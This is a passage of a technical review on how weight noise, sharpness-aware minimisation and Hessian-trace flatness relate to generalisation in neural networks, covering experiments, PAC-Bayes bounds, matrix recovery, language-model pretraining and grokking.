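The remedy is to perturb one layer at a time. If the network has M layers, each step picks one at random and gives its weights noise with standard deviation σ√M. Each layer gets M times the variance in one step out of M, so the average trace penalty is the same as before. Products of perturbations in different layers no longer occur. In the example, this reduces the average rise in the loss from 0.26 to 0.01 and the mean squared length of the gradient from 53 to about 2. (The noise in a single step is no longer isotropic, but its covariance averaged over steps is still σ²I.)

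Orvieto and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. In a linear network with 50 hidden units, both methods minimised the loss with the trace penalty added. With 300 units, only layer-by-layer noise came close to the minimum. They also trained ReLU networks with up to five hidden layers of 5,000 units each on 1,024 pictures of clothing, and layer-by-layer noise gave the best test accuracy. In the five-layer networks it also gave the lowest Hessian trace.

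In a wide convolutional network trained with noise, the trace of the Hessian oscillated around zero. This suggests that positive and negative curvatures cancelled, not that the loss surface was extremely flat.

They also tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from an SGD recipe that reaches about 94.4% test accuracy. They trained for 150 epochs with batches of 128 and stopped the noise at epoch 135 so that the network could converge before they measured the Hessian trace. Layer-by-layer noise raised accuracy by up to 0.3 percentage points. Noise in all the weights at once helped only when σ was very small and hurt accuracy above σ = 0.1. The trace rose sharply at σ = 0.1, the opposite of what the small-noise formula predicts for noise added before computing the gradient.

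### The part of the Hessian that a good fit removes

Another explanation concerns what the trace measures while the model still makes errors. For squared loss, as shown earlier, the Hessian has two parts. The first, the Gauss–Newton matrix, depends only on the gradients of the model's outputs. The second averages each example's error times ∇²f, the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Many analyses leave out the second part because it is zero once the model fits every example, and weight noise then looks like a penalty on the gradients of the outputs. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, argue that leaving it out is a mistake, because the noise penalises both parts throughout training.

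The second part can be negative. If the model's output is 0.5 too high on an example and ∇²f has a trace of −10 there, their product has a trace of −5. Training can therefore lower the penalty by giving the outputs curvature opposite in sign to their errors, without making the predictions less sensitive to the weights. This part disappears as the errors do, but by then it may have affected which features the network learned.

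Dauphin and colleagues trained a 50-layer classifier on ImageNet and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Penalising only the Gauss–Newton part performed about as well as penalising the gradient of the loss directly. Weight noise, which also penalises the second part, often fails to give the same benefit. They conclude that the second part strongly affects performance on new data and that a theory of weight noise must include it.

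Their experiments with gradient penalties add indirect support. Without a penalty, networks with ReLU units and networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. A moderate gradient penalty raised the accuracy of the GELU networks and lowered that of the ReLU networks. The two kinds of unit behave similarly except in their second derivatives, which enter only the second part of the Hessian. Adding an artificial second derivative to ReLU, or removing it from GELU, changed how well the penalty worked.

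The argument is less straightforward for weight noise in ReLU networks. The output of a plain ReLU network is linear in each individual weight except at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off. Away from the kinks, the diagonal of ∇²f is therefore zero, so the second part adds nothing to the trace. Orvieto and colleagues use this property to drop the second part from their formula.

However, noise of a realistic size does push inputs across the kink in ReLU units. A ReLU unit with an input of 0 outputs 0, but adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to that input raises its average output to 0.04. The trace at the unperturbed weights does not reflect this effect. Dauphin and colleagues' explanation therefore applies most directly to smooth units such as GELU. For ReLU networks, it is a reason to distrust the trace as a summary of what the noise does.

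### Noise and the edge of stability

By 2025 there was also evidence that the variance of the noise can be useful. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* studies a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution over the weights. In its simplest form, the distribution is Gaussian with a fixed covariance σ²I, and the method learns only the mean. This is gradient descent with isotropic noise added to the weights before computing the gradient, which is averaged over N perturbations per step.

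When plain gradient descent trains a network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue often rises until it reaches the stability limit 2/η and then stays near it. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Noise lowers the limit. Along a direction with curvature λ, a step from distance m to the minimum reduces the average loss only if

λ < (2/η) · m²/(m² + σ²/N)

With η = 0.1, the limit without noise is 20. If m is as large as the typical averaged perturbation, σ/√N, the limit falls to 10. Stronger noise or fewer perturbations per step should therefore keep gradient descent out of sharper regions.

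Results from full-batch training on CIFAR-10 agreed with this prediction for a fully connected network, a 20-layer residual network and a vision transformer. In all three, the largest eigenvalue was lower and test accuracy was higher with isotropic noise than with plain gradient descent. In the fully connected network, the eigenvalue fell further as σ increased or N decreased, at each of three step sizes, although some runs with very strong noise diverged. Noise from a distribution with more extreme values lowered the eigenvalue further.

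The measured eigenvalue also followed the predicted limit closely, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks. On a quadratic loss with any fixed curvature below 2/η, the fluctuations grow until m² averages

ηλσ²/(N(2 − ηλ))

Putting this value of m² into the condition above turns it into an equality, so the curvature and the limit would agree on average even if the noise did not affect the curvature. Changing σ or N changed the final eigenvalue, which is better evidence that the noise does affect it.

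The effect of N seems to conflict with the fine-tuning results of Zhang, Li and Ju. Averaging more perturbations reduces the variance without changing the trace penalty. This led to sharper solutions in the 2025 experiments, whereas removing variance in fine-tuning led to flatter ones. The 2025 comparison measured the largest eigenvalue, while the fine-tuning experiments measured the trace. The 2025 experiments also used full-batch training with a large constant step size, which can reach the edge of stability, where variance lowers the limit on curvature. Fine-tuning with smaller steps may stay well below that edge, where variance only interferes with the trace penalty. Varying the step size and N while measuring both quantities would test this explanation, but no experiment here did so.

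### Stronger noise

Weight noise has a clearer benefit when the weights will also be noisy after training, as on analogue chips, which store weights as physical quantities and can't reproduce them exactly. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and compared SAM with adding noise to the weights before computing the gradient. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that a convolutional layer applies across the image. This scaling makes the noise isotropic within a filter but not across the network, and it prevents the network from weakening the noise's effect simply by growing its weights.

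The table gives test accuracy with noise of different strengths in the final weights. For each method, it shows the best of the constant training strengths they tried:

| Noise in the final weights (σ) | SGD | Weight noise in training | SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79.3% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

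Without noise in the final weights, training with noise gave slightly lower accuracy than SGD at every noise strength, while moderate SAM gave higher accuracy than SGD. With strong noise in the final weights, training with noise gave by far the highest accuracy. Jacobson and colleagues didn't report the trace, but the loss of accuracy under noise directly measures how robust the solution is, even when the noise is too strong for the trace formula to apply.

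The best training noise was always stronger than the noise in the final weights. For example, when the final σ was 0.05, training with 0.06 worked best. A network trained at the matching strength had higher training accuracy under that noise but generalized less well to new images.

Raising the noise gradually also helped. At a final σ of 0.07, accuracy was 61.4% with constant noise and 65.3% when the training noise grew quadratically from zero. According to Jacobson and colleagues, strong noise early on moves training into flat regions where the loss is still high and small gradients slow progress. Zhang, Li and Ju had tried two increasing schedules with much weaker noise and found no significant benefit, which is consistent with this explanation.

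The best training method differed between simulations of two types of analogue memory. On resistive memory, which has large errors, accuracy was 65.6% with SGD, 68.4% with SAM and 74.0% with weight noise. On a type of flash memory with small errors, SAM had the highest accuracy, at 80.3%, and weight noise did slightly worse than SGD.

Isotropic noise can sometimes match SAM on undisturbed weights too. Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the images. They averaged the results over three runs and the last 50 of 250 epochs:

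| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 99.96% | 78.1% |
| Isotropic noise, σ = 0.0625 | 98.5% | 79.5% |
| Isotropic noise, σ = 0.075 | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Isotropic noise, σ = 0.0875 | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| SAM | 99.996% | 80.5% |

The best isotropic noise gained two percentage points over SGD, compared with 0.3 in the earlier experiments on the same architecture. The baseline here was much weaker, which leaves more room for regularisation to help. SAM reached a similar validation accuracy while fitting almost all the training data, so the two methods probably don't improve the network in the same way. (The SAM run used weight decay and the others in the table didn't. With the same weight decay, SGD reached only 76.7%.)

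Han and colleagues also replaced SAM's perturbation with a random one of equal length, and the benefit disappeared. This is a weak test of isotropic noise because SAM's perturbations are so short. In Jacobson and colleagues' SAM runs, the best length for undisturbed weights was 0.2. Spread randomly over 11 million weights, that length gives a standard deviation of only 0.00006 per weight. The isotropic noise that worked best was more than a thousand times as strong. SAM can use a short perturbation because it moves the weights in a steep direction, while a random perturbation has only a small component in that direction.

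To test the effect of the trace more directly, they penalised it explicitly, but only for the final layer's weights. The penalised networks generally did better than SGD and clearly worse than SAM. Since nearly all the weights are in other layers, the experiment doesn't establish what a penalty on the full trace would do.

### Language models and private training

There is less evidence on language models, and it comes mostly from small or older ones. Zhang, Li and Ju fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, to write out its reasoning before answering questions. On one set of common-sense questions, two-sided noise gave a trace of 208, compared with 288 for SAM and 372 for SGD, and accuracy rose from 27.7% with SGD to 39.2%. On another set, the trace fell from 294 to 193 and accuracy rose from 68.9% to 75.2%.

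They also trained a model from scratch to match images with captions, using 3.3 million pairs. The Hessian trace was 220 with SGD, 144 with SAM and 119 with two-sided noise. The last two values had standard deviations of 20 and 34 over five runs, so the difference is uncertain. All of these tests used the two-sided method, so they don't show that plain noise would do as well.

Gradient-free training has the same average trace penalty. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that it also lowered the estimated trace when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text. This extends their earlier results on convex problems.

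The results for larger models come from variational methods that learn a separate noise strength for each weight. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which such methods trained GPT-2 from scratch to a better validation score than AdamW, a standard optimiser, and improved the accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 2.8%. This noise isn't isotropic, because it is usually weaker where the estimated curvature is high. The results support adding noise to the weights before computing the gradient in general, but they don't show whether equal noise in every weight would work at that scale.

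Differentially private training adds isotropic noise to limit how much a model reveals about any one training example. The standard method caps the length of each example's gradient at C, averages the gradients over a batch of B examples, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC/B, where z sets the strength of the protection. It computes the gradients at the unperturbed weights, so this is noise after the step, and the theory gives no reason to expect a trace penalty.

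The noise can still move the weights a long way. With C = 1, z = 1, B = 1,000 and η = 0.1, each step perturbs every weight by about 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, the random walk moves the weights about 0.01 along each flat direction, or about 33 in total if nearly all of 11 million directions are flat. Shortening the gradients also changes the average step, because it reduces the influence of examples with large gradients. An experiment on the trace would therefore need a control run that shortens the gradients but adds no noise.

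## Does a lower trace mean better performance on new data?

A lower trace sometimes means better performance on new data. In several simple models, the minimum with the lowest trace is provably the true solution, and in some sets of language models, a lower trace correlated with better results on new tasks. But some networks at the flattest possible minima still fail on new data, and sharpness predicts accuracy poorly across varied collections of models.

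Three claims about flatness and generalisation, which is performance on new data, are easy to confuse. The first is that flatness correlates with generalisation, so flatter networks tend to do better. The second is that flatness guarantees generalisation, so a flat enough network can't do badly. The third is that flatness causes generalisation, so making a network flatter improves its performance on new data. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

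### A bound from perturbed weights

PAC-Bayes bounds limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a random distribution of weights, so they fit naturally with isotropic noise. The argument goes as follows:

1. Before looking at the training data, choose a distribution over weights, called the prior. For fine-tuning, this can be a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, with variance σ² in each weight.
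2. After training, centre a Gaussian with the same variance on the trained weights. This is the posterior.
3. Measure how far the posterior is from the prior. The standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ².
4. With high probability over the choice of training examples, the posterior's average loss on new data is at most a constant times its average training loss, plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the divergence and shrinks with the number of examples.

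The posterior's average training loss is the smoothed loss, which is what training minimises when the noise comes before the gradient.

*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* turns this into a bound for the unperturbed network by replacing each average over perturbed weights with the loss plus (σ²/2)·Tr H. Stronger noise makes the trace term larger and the distance penalty smaller. Choosing σ to balance them gives

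new loss ≤ (1 + ε) · training loss + (1 + ε) · √(Cαr²/n) + smaller terms

Here n is the number of training examples, not the number of weights. The radius r is the largest distance that fine-tuning may move the weights, C is the largest possible loss on one example, and ε is a small positive number. The sharpness α is the largest Hessian trace for any single example, seen or unseen, at any weights within that radius.

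For example, with C = 1, α = 2,000, r = 0.5 and n = 50,000, the square root is 0.1. Halving α lowers it to 0.07, and halving r lowers it to 0.05.

A low trace at the end of training doesn't guarantee that this bound is small, because α is a maximum over the whole region and over unseen data. Zhang, Li and Ju report that their bound matches the size of the gaps they observed between training and test loss, while some earlier bounds were orders of magnitude too large. However, their comparison uses traces measured at the trained weights, and α could be much higher.

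The bound is also only an upper limit. A network with a large α may still do well, so the bound can't prove that the flatter of two networks is better. It assumes that the Hessian changes smoothly with the weights, which isn't true at the kinks of a ReLU network. It also applies equally to one-sided and two-sided noise, so it can't explain why two-sided noise worked better until someone measures the traces.

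### When the flattest solution is the true one

Matrix sensing, where many different matrices can fit the same measurements, has a much stronger guarantee. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) write the model as LRᵀ. The factors L and R can have far more entries than there are measurements of the true matrix M.

For random Gaussian measurements, they prove that every flattest solution recovers M exactly, with high probability. The number of measurements has to exceed a constant times the rank of M times its larger dimension. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 2, that is a constant times 2,000, although the matrix has a million entries. ("Flattest" here means the lowest trace after dividing the part from L by the number of rows of M and the part from R by the number of columns. For square matrices, this ranks solutions in the same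 order as the ordinary trace.)

The proof starts with the flattest factorisation of each matrix X that fits the measurements. The Hessian's trace at that factorisation is proportional to the nuclear norm of D₁XD₂, where D₁ and D₂ depend only on the measurements. With enough measurements, both are close to multiples of the identity, so the flattest solution nearly minimises the nuclear norm of X. The rest of the proof shows that M is the only such X that attains the lowest trace.

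Ding and colleagues also prove exact recovery in several related problems, including separating a low-rank matrix from sparse errors and fitting a network with one hidden layer of squared units. For matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix from a random subset of its entries, they prove only approximate recovery. In their simulations of matrix completion, though, the flattest solution recovered the matrix exactly about as often as the solution with the smallest nuclear norm did.

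These simulations used convex optimisation, not noisy training, to find the flattest solution. Zhang, Li and Ju tested noisy training on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5. Plain gradient descent, noise before the gradient and two-sided noise all brought the training error close to zero. On new measurements, plain gradient descent did badly, but both noisy methods generalised, two-sided noise best of all. All three methods used the same model and data, so this is good evidence that the noise caused the improvement in this problem.

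The guarantee doesn't extend to every deeper model. In another example, Ding and colleagues try to recover a vector x with few non-zero entries, writing each entry xᵢ as a product of k weights. The trace for one entry is lowest when its k weights have equal size, and it is then proportional to |xᵢ|^(2 − 2/k). With k = 2, the flattest solution minimises the sum of the absolute values, which favours sparse vectors. As k grows, the exponent approaches 2 and this preference disappears.

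Suppose two vectors fit the same data. One has a single entry of 1, and the other has ten entries of 0.2. The table gives a number proportional to the lowest trace at each depth:

| Weights per entry (k) | One entry of 1 | Ten entries of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 |

When k is 4 or more, the dense vector is flatter. In simulations with 1,000 entries, the flattest solution was exact at k = 2, and its error grew markedly with depth. Depth alone doesn't explain the error, though, since Ahn and colleagues cite a 2023 result that extends the recovery guarantee to deep linear networks, whose layers are matrices.

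### Language models with the same pretraining loss

Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is often close to their training loss, so the question for them is how well they adapt to other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that the trace could predict how well models adapt when the pretraining loss could not.

Liu and colleagues generated artificial text from known probability models, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained networks to fill in hidden words until the networks nearly reached that loss, then measured how well a simple classifier could solve a new task using the networks' internal representations.

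Two networks with 235 million weights reached the same pretraining loss, 3.20, one through ordinary training and the other with an extra objective designed to harm performance on later tasks. The ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the other had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among networks of different sizes with almost the same pretraining loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as size increased. (To make these traces comparable, each small network was treated as a large one with duplicated weights.) Training for longer after the loss had levelled off also lowered the trace and improved accuracy by a few percentage points.

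Liu and colleagues also explain why the trace might fall. No model can predict every word of a text with certainty, so minibatch noise remains even at the lowest possible loss. At that loss, the noise's covariance equals the Hessian, so it moves the weights towards a lower trace in the same way as label noise. They prove this for SGD, but trained the transformers in their experiments with AdamW.

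They prove that the flattest network transfers to a new task for one small artificial language. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network fills in a hidden one. It can do this by counting with two neurons, or by combining many random neurons whose outputs partly cancel. Both methods reach zero loss, but the cancellation raises the trace, so the flattest network counts. The new task is to find the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets in any sequence. Given n examples, the flattest network learns this task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

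Outside this artificial language, the evidence is correlational. The models compared differed in training objective, size or training time, and any of these differences could improve accuracy for reasons other than a lower trace.

The same difficulty affects *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026), a study of realistic models. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. Yano and colleagues compared this with a constant learning rate in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The constant rate raised the pretraining loss by 0.07 and 0.13 respectively, but after fine-tuning, those models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best alternative.

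In the 1-billion-parameter model, lowering the learning rate made the trace two to three times as high. Across the seven learning-rate schedules, the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.71. With so few schedules, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The schedule could also affect the trace and the score independently. And a model trained at a constant rate hasn't settled, so its trace isn't measured at a minimum with the same loss as the others.

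### Correlations across many models

Early evidence from image classifiers suggested that lower sharpness goes with better performance on new data. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a 2019 study that tested more than 40 quantities as predictors of generalisation and found that measures of sharpness predicted it best.

In a later study, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, however, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness was a poor indicator of performance on new data in modern settings, even with measures that rescaling can't change. The correlation was clearly positive in some narrow groups, such as residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one particular combination of data augmentation and image mixing. It disappeared when they compared all the models together, and it was much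 weaker for vision transformers even within groups. They advise against general statements such as "flatter minima generalize better".

A correlation can hold within groups and fail across them if another factor changes both quantities. For example, a type of data augmentation might make networks both sharper and more accurate. The flatter of two networks with the same augmentation could then be more accurate, while the flattest network overall could be one of the least accurate.

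Even a single training method can show both patterns. In fine-tuning experiments on one image dataset, Zhang, Li and Ju varied the radius of SAM, which sets how far it perturbs the weights:

| SAM radius | Trace of the Hessian | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 4,920 | 73.6% |
| 0.002 | 4,347 | 74.4% |
| 0.005 | 4,016 | 74.8% |
| 0.01 | 3,918 | 75.2% |
| 0.02 | 3,159 | 76.6% |
| 0.05 | 3,028 | 73.8% |

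Up to a radius of 0.02, a lower trace went with higher accuracy. At 0.05, the trace was the lowest, but accuracy fell almost to its starting value.

### Flat networks that memorise

Counterexamples show that a lower trace does not guarantee better performance on new data. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) describes three outcomes in two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and the architecture. In some cases, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the networks that sharpness-minimising algorithms find. In the third group, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well. Low sharpness alone cannot explain this success, because the networks that generalise badly are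 also among the flattest.

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, gives an example that is simple enough to check by hand. Each input x has d entries of +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. Two ReLU networks fit all n training examples perfectly:

- The memorising network has one neuron for each training example. The neuron switches on only when the input matches that example in every entry, so the network outputs 0 for any input it hasn't seen.
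- The generalising network has one neuron for each possible combination of the first few entries. With the first two, that makes four neurons, and the network is correct on every input.

In both networks, exactly one neuron is active on each training example. Its input is a positive number r, and its output weight is 1/r or −1/r. At a perfect fit, the trace is the mean squared gradient norm of the output. The derivative with respect to the output weight is r, and the derivatives with respect to the d input weights and the bias all have size 1/r. The trace is therefore the same for both networks:

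Tr H = r² + (d + 1)/r²

With d = 24 and r² = 5, both traces are 10, the lowest value that any r gives. For 1,000 training examples, however, the networks differ in other ways:

| | Memorising | Generalising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace of the Hessian | 10 | 10 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.01 | about 1.4 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2.8 million | 61 |
| Output on new inputs | Always 0 | Always correct |

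The memorising network even looks flatter when flatness is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Each of its neurons responds to one example, so its curvature is spread over 1,000 directions, while much of the generalising network's curvature is concentrated in a few. The generalising network does have smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

This construction applies directly to isotropic noise added before the gradient is computed. Small noise raises the average training loss equally in both networks, so the trace penalty does not favour the one that generalises.

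### Does making a network flatter make it generalise?

Harwani also tested cause and effect in networks that show grokking. In grokking, a network quickly fits its training data but does badly on new data until, after much more training, it abruptly generalises. A 2025 study had argued that flatness is necessary for this change.

The task was addition modulo a prime number, 97 or 113. For example, 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97. Small transformers with one or two layers were trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and the other 70% served as new data. Some runs used SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Harwani counted a run as generalising if its accuracy exceeded 99% on both the training data and the new data.

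None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, and neither did any of the 20 runs with neither SAM nor weight decay. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs did, most of which also used SAM. The table gives averages over up to five runs for the one-layer network and addition modulo 97:

| Training | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Accuracy on new data | Epochs until generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
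| Neither method | 0.0017 | 26% | Never |
| SAM alone, radius 1.25 | 0.00001 | 34% | Never |
| Weight decay alone | 0.16 | 99.9% | 11,169 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 1 | 0.73 | 100% | 2,798 |

Low sharpness was not enough to make these networks generalise, and networks with much higher sharpness did generalise, which is evidence against flatness as the cause of generalisation in this task. It's less clear how flat the SAM solutions really were. The experiments used cross-entropy, whose curvature falls as a model becomes more confident, and without weight decay the weights and the confidence can keep growing.

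Adding SAM to weight decay made generalisation up to four times as fast. In two-layer networks, the largest speed-ups were 2.0 and 1.6, and at one radius SAM slowed generalisation by about 10%. These speed-ups are measured in epochs, and SAM computes two gradients per step, so a twofold speed-up saves no computation and a fourfold one saves about half.

Harwani explains the speed-up by SAM's stricter stability condition. In a simplified model of SAM, the usual condition on the curvature, λ < 2/η, becomes λ(1 + γλ) < 2/η, where γ grows with the SAM radius. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the limit on λ falls from 20 to 10. As weight decay shrinks the weights of the memorising network, its curvature can enter the range between these limits, where SAM drives the weights away but gradient descent doesn't.

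This explains how SAM could leave a memorising solution, but not why it would settle at a generalising one. In the construction above, the generalising network's largest eigenvalue is never smaller than the memorising network's at the same r, so SAM is unstable at the generalising network whenever it is unstable at the memorising one. Something else, such as the smaller weights that weight decay favours, must determine where training ends.

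The experiments tested SAM, not injected noise, and measured the Hessian's largest eigenvalue instead of its trace, so they don't show whether adding isotropic noise before computing the gradient would make these networks generalise. SAM also sped up training with weight decay on image and text datasets, but ordinary training already generalises on those datasets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of flatness.

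### When training never settles

With large learning rates, the weights may keep moving over a complicated set of points, and the trace at any one of them may be the wrong thing to measure. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, prove a bound on the largest gap between training loss and loss on new data anywhere in that set. The bound depends on the set's "sharpness dimension", which they calculate from all the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

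In the simplest case, a gradient step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by |1 − ηλ|. To find the sharpness dimension, take the logarithms of these factors and add them up from the largest down. The dimension is the number of terms that fit before the sum becomes negative, plus a fraction for the next term. For η = 0.1 and three weights:

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Sharpness dimension |
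| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 5, 5 | 35 | 25 | 1.58 |
| 25, 8, 2 | 35 | 25 | 2.11 |

Both rows have the same trace and largest eigenvalue, but the dimension differs because the eigenvalue of 2 shrinks displacements only slowly.

Tuci and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier with 12,960 weights, varying the learning rate and batch size. The sharpness dimension correlated better with the gap between training and test performance than the other measures they tried, while a measure based on the most unstable direction had a weak negative correlation. In grokking experiments, the trace correlated with the gap in most configurations but was less reliable than the sharpness dimension. They also trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch. With the AdamW optimiser, the gap tended to be smaller when the largest eigenvalue was higher, the opposite of what the flatness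 hypothesis predicts. They didn't report the trace for GPT-2.

The sharpness dimension may be more useful for ranking networks than for guaranteeing performance. A flat direction has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so at the edge of stability every flat direction adds one to the dimension. For the earlier example network with a million weights and ten thousand training examples, the dimension would be at least 990,000. The bound grows with the square root of the dimension divided by the number of examples, so here it would be too large to guarantee anything.
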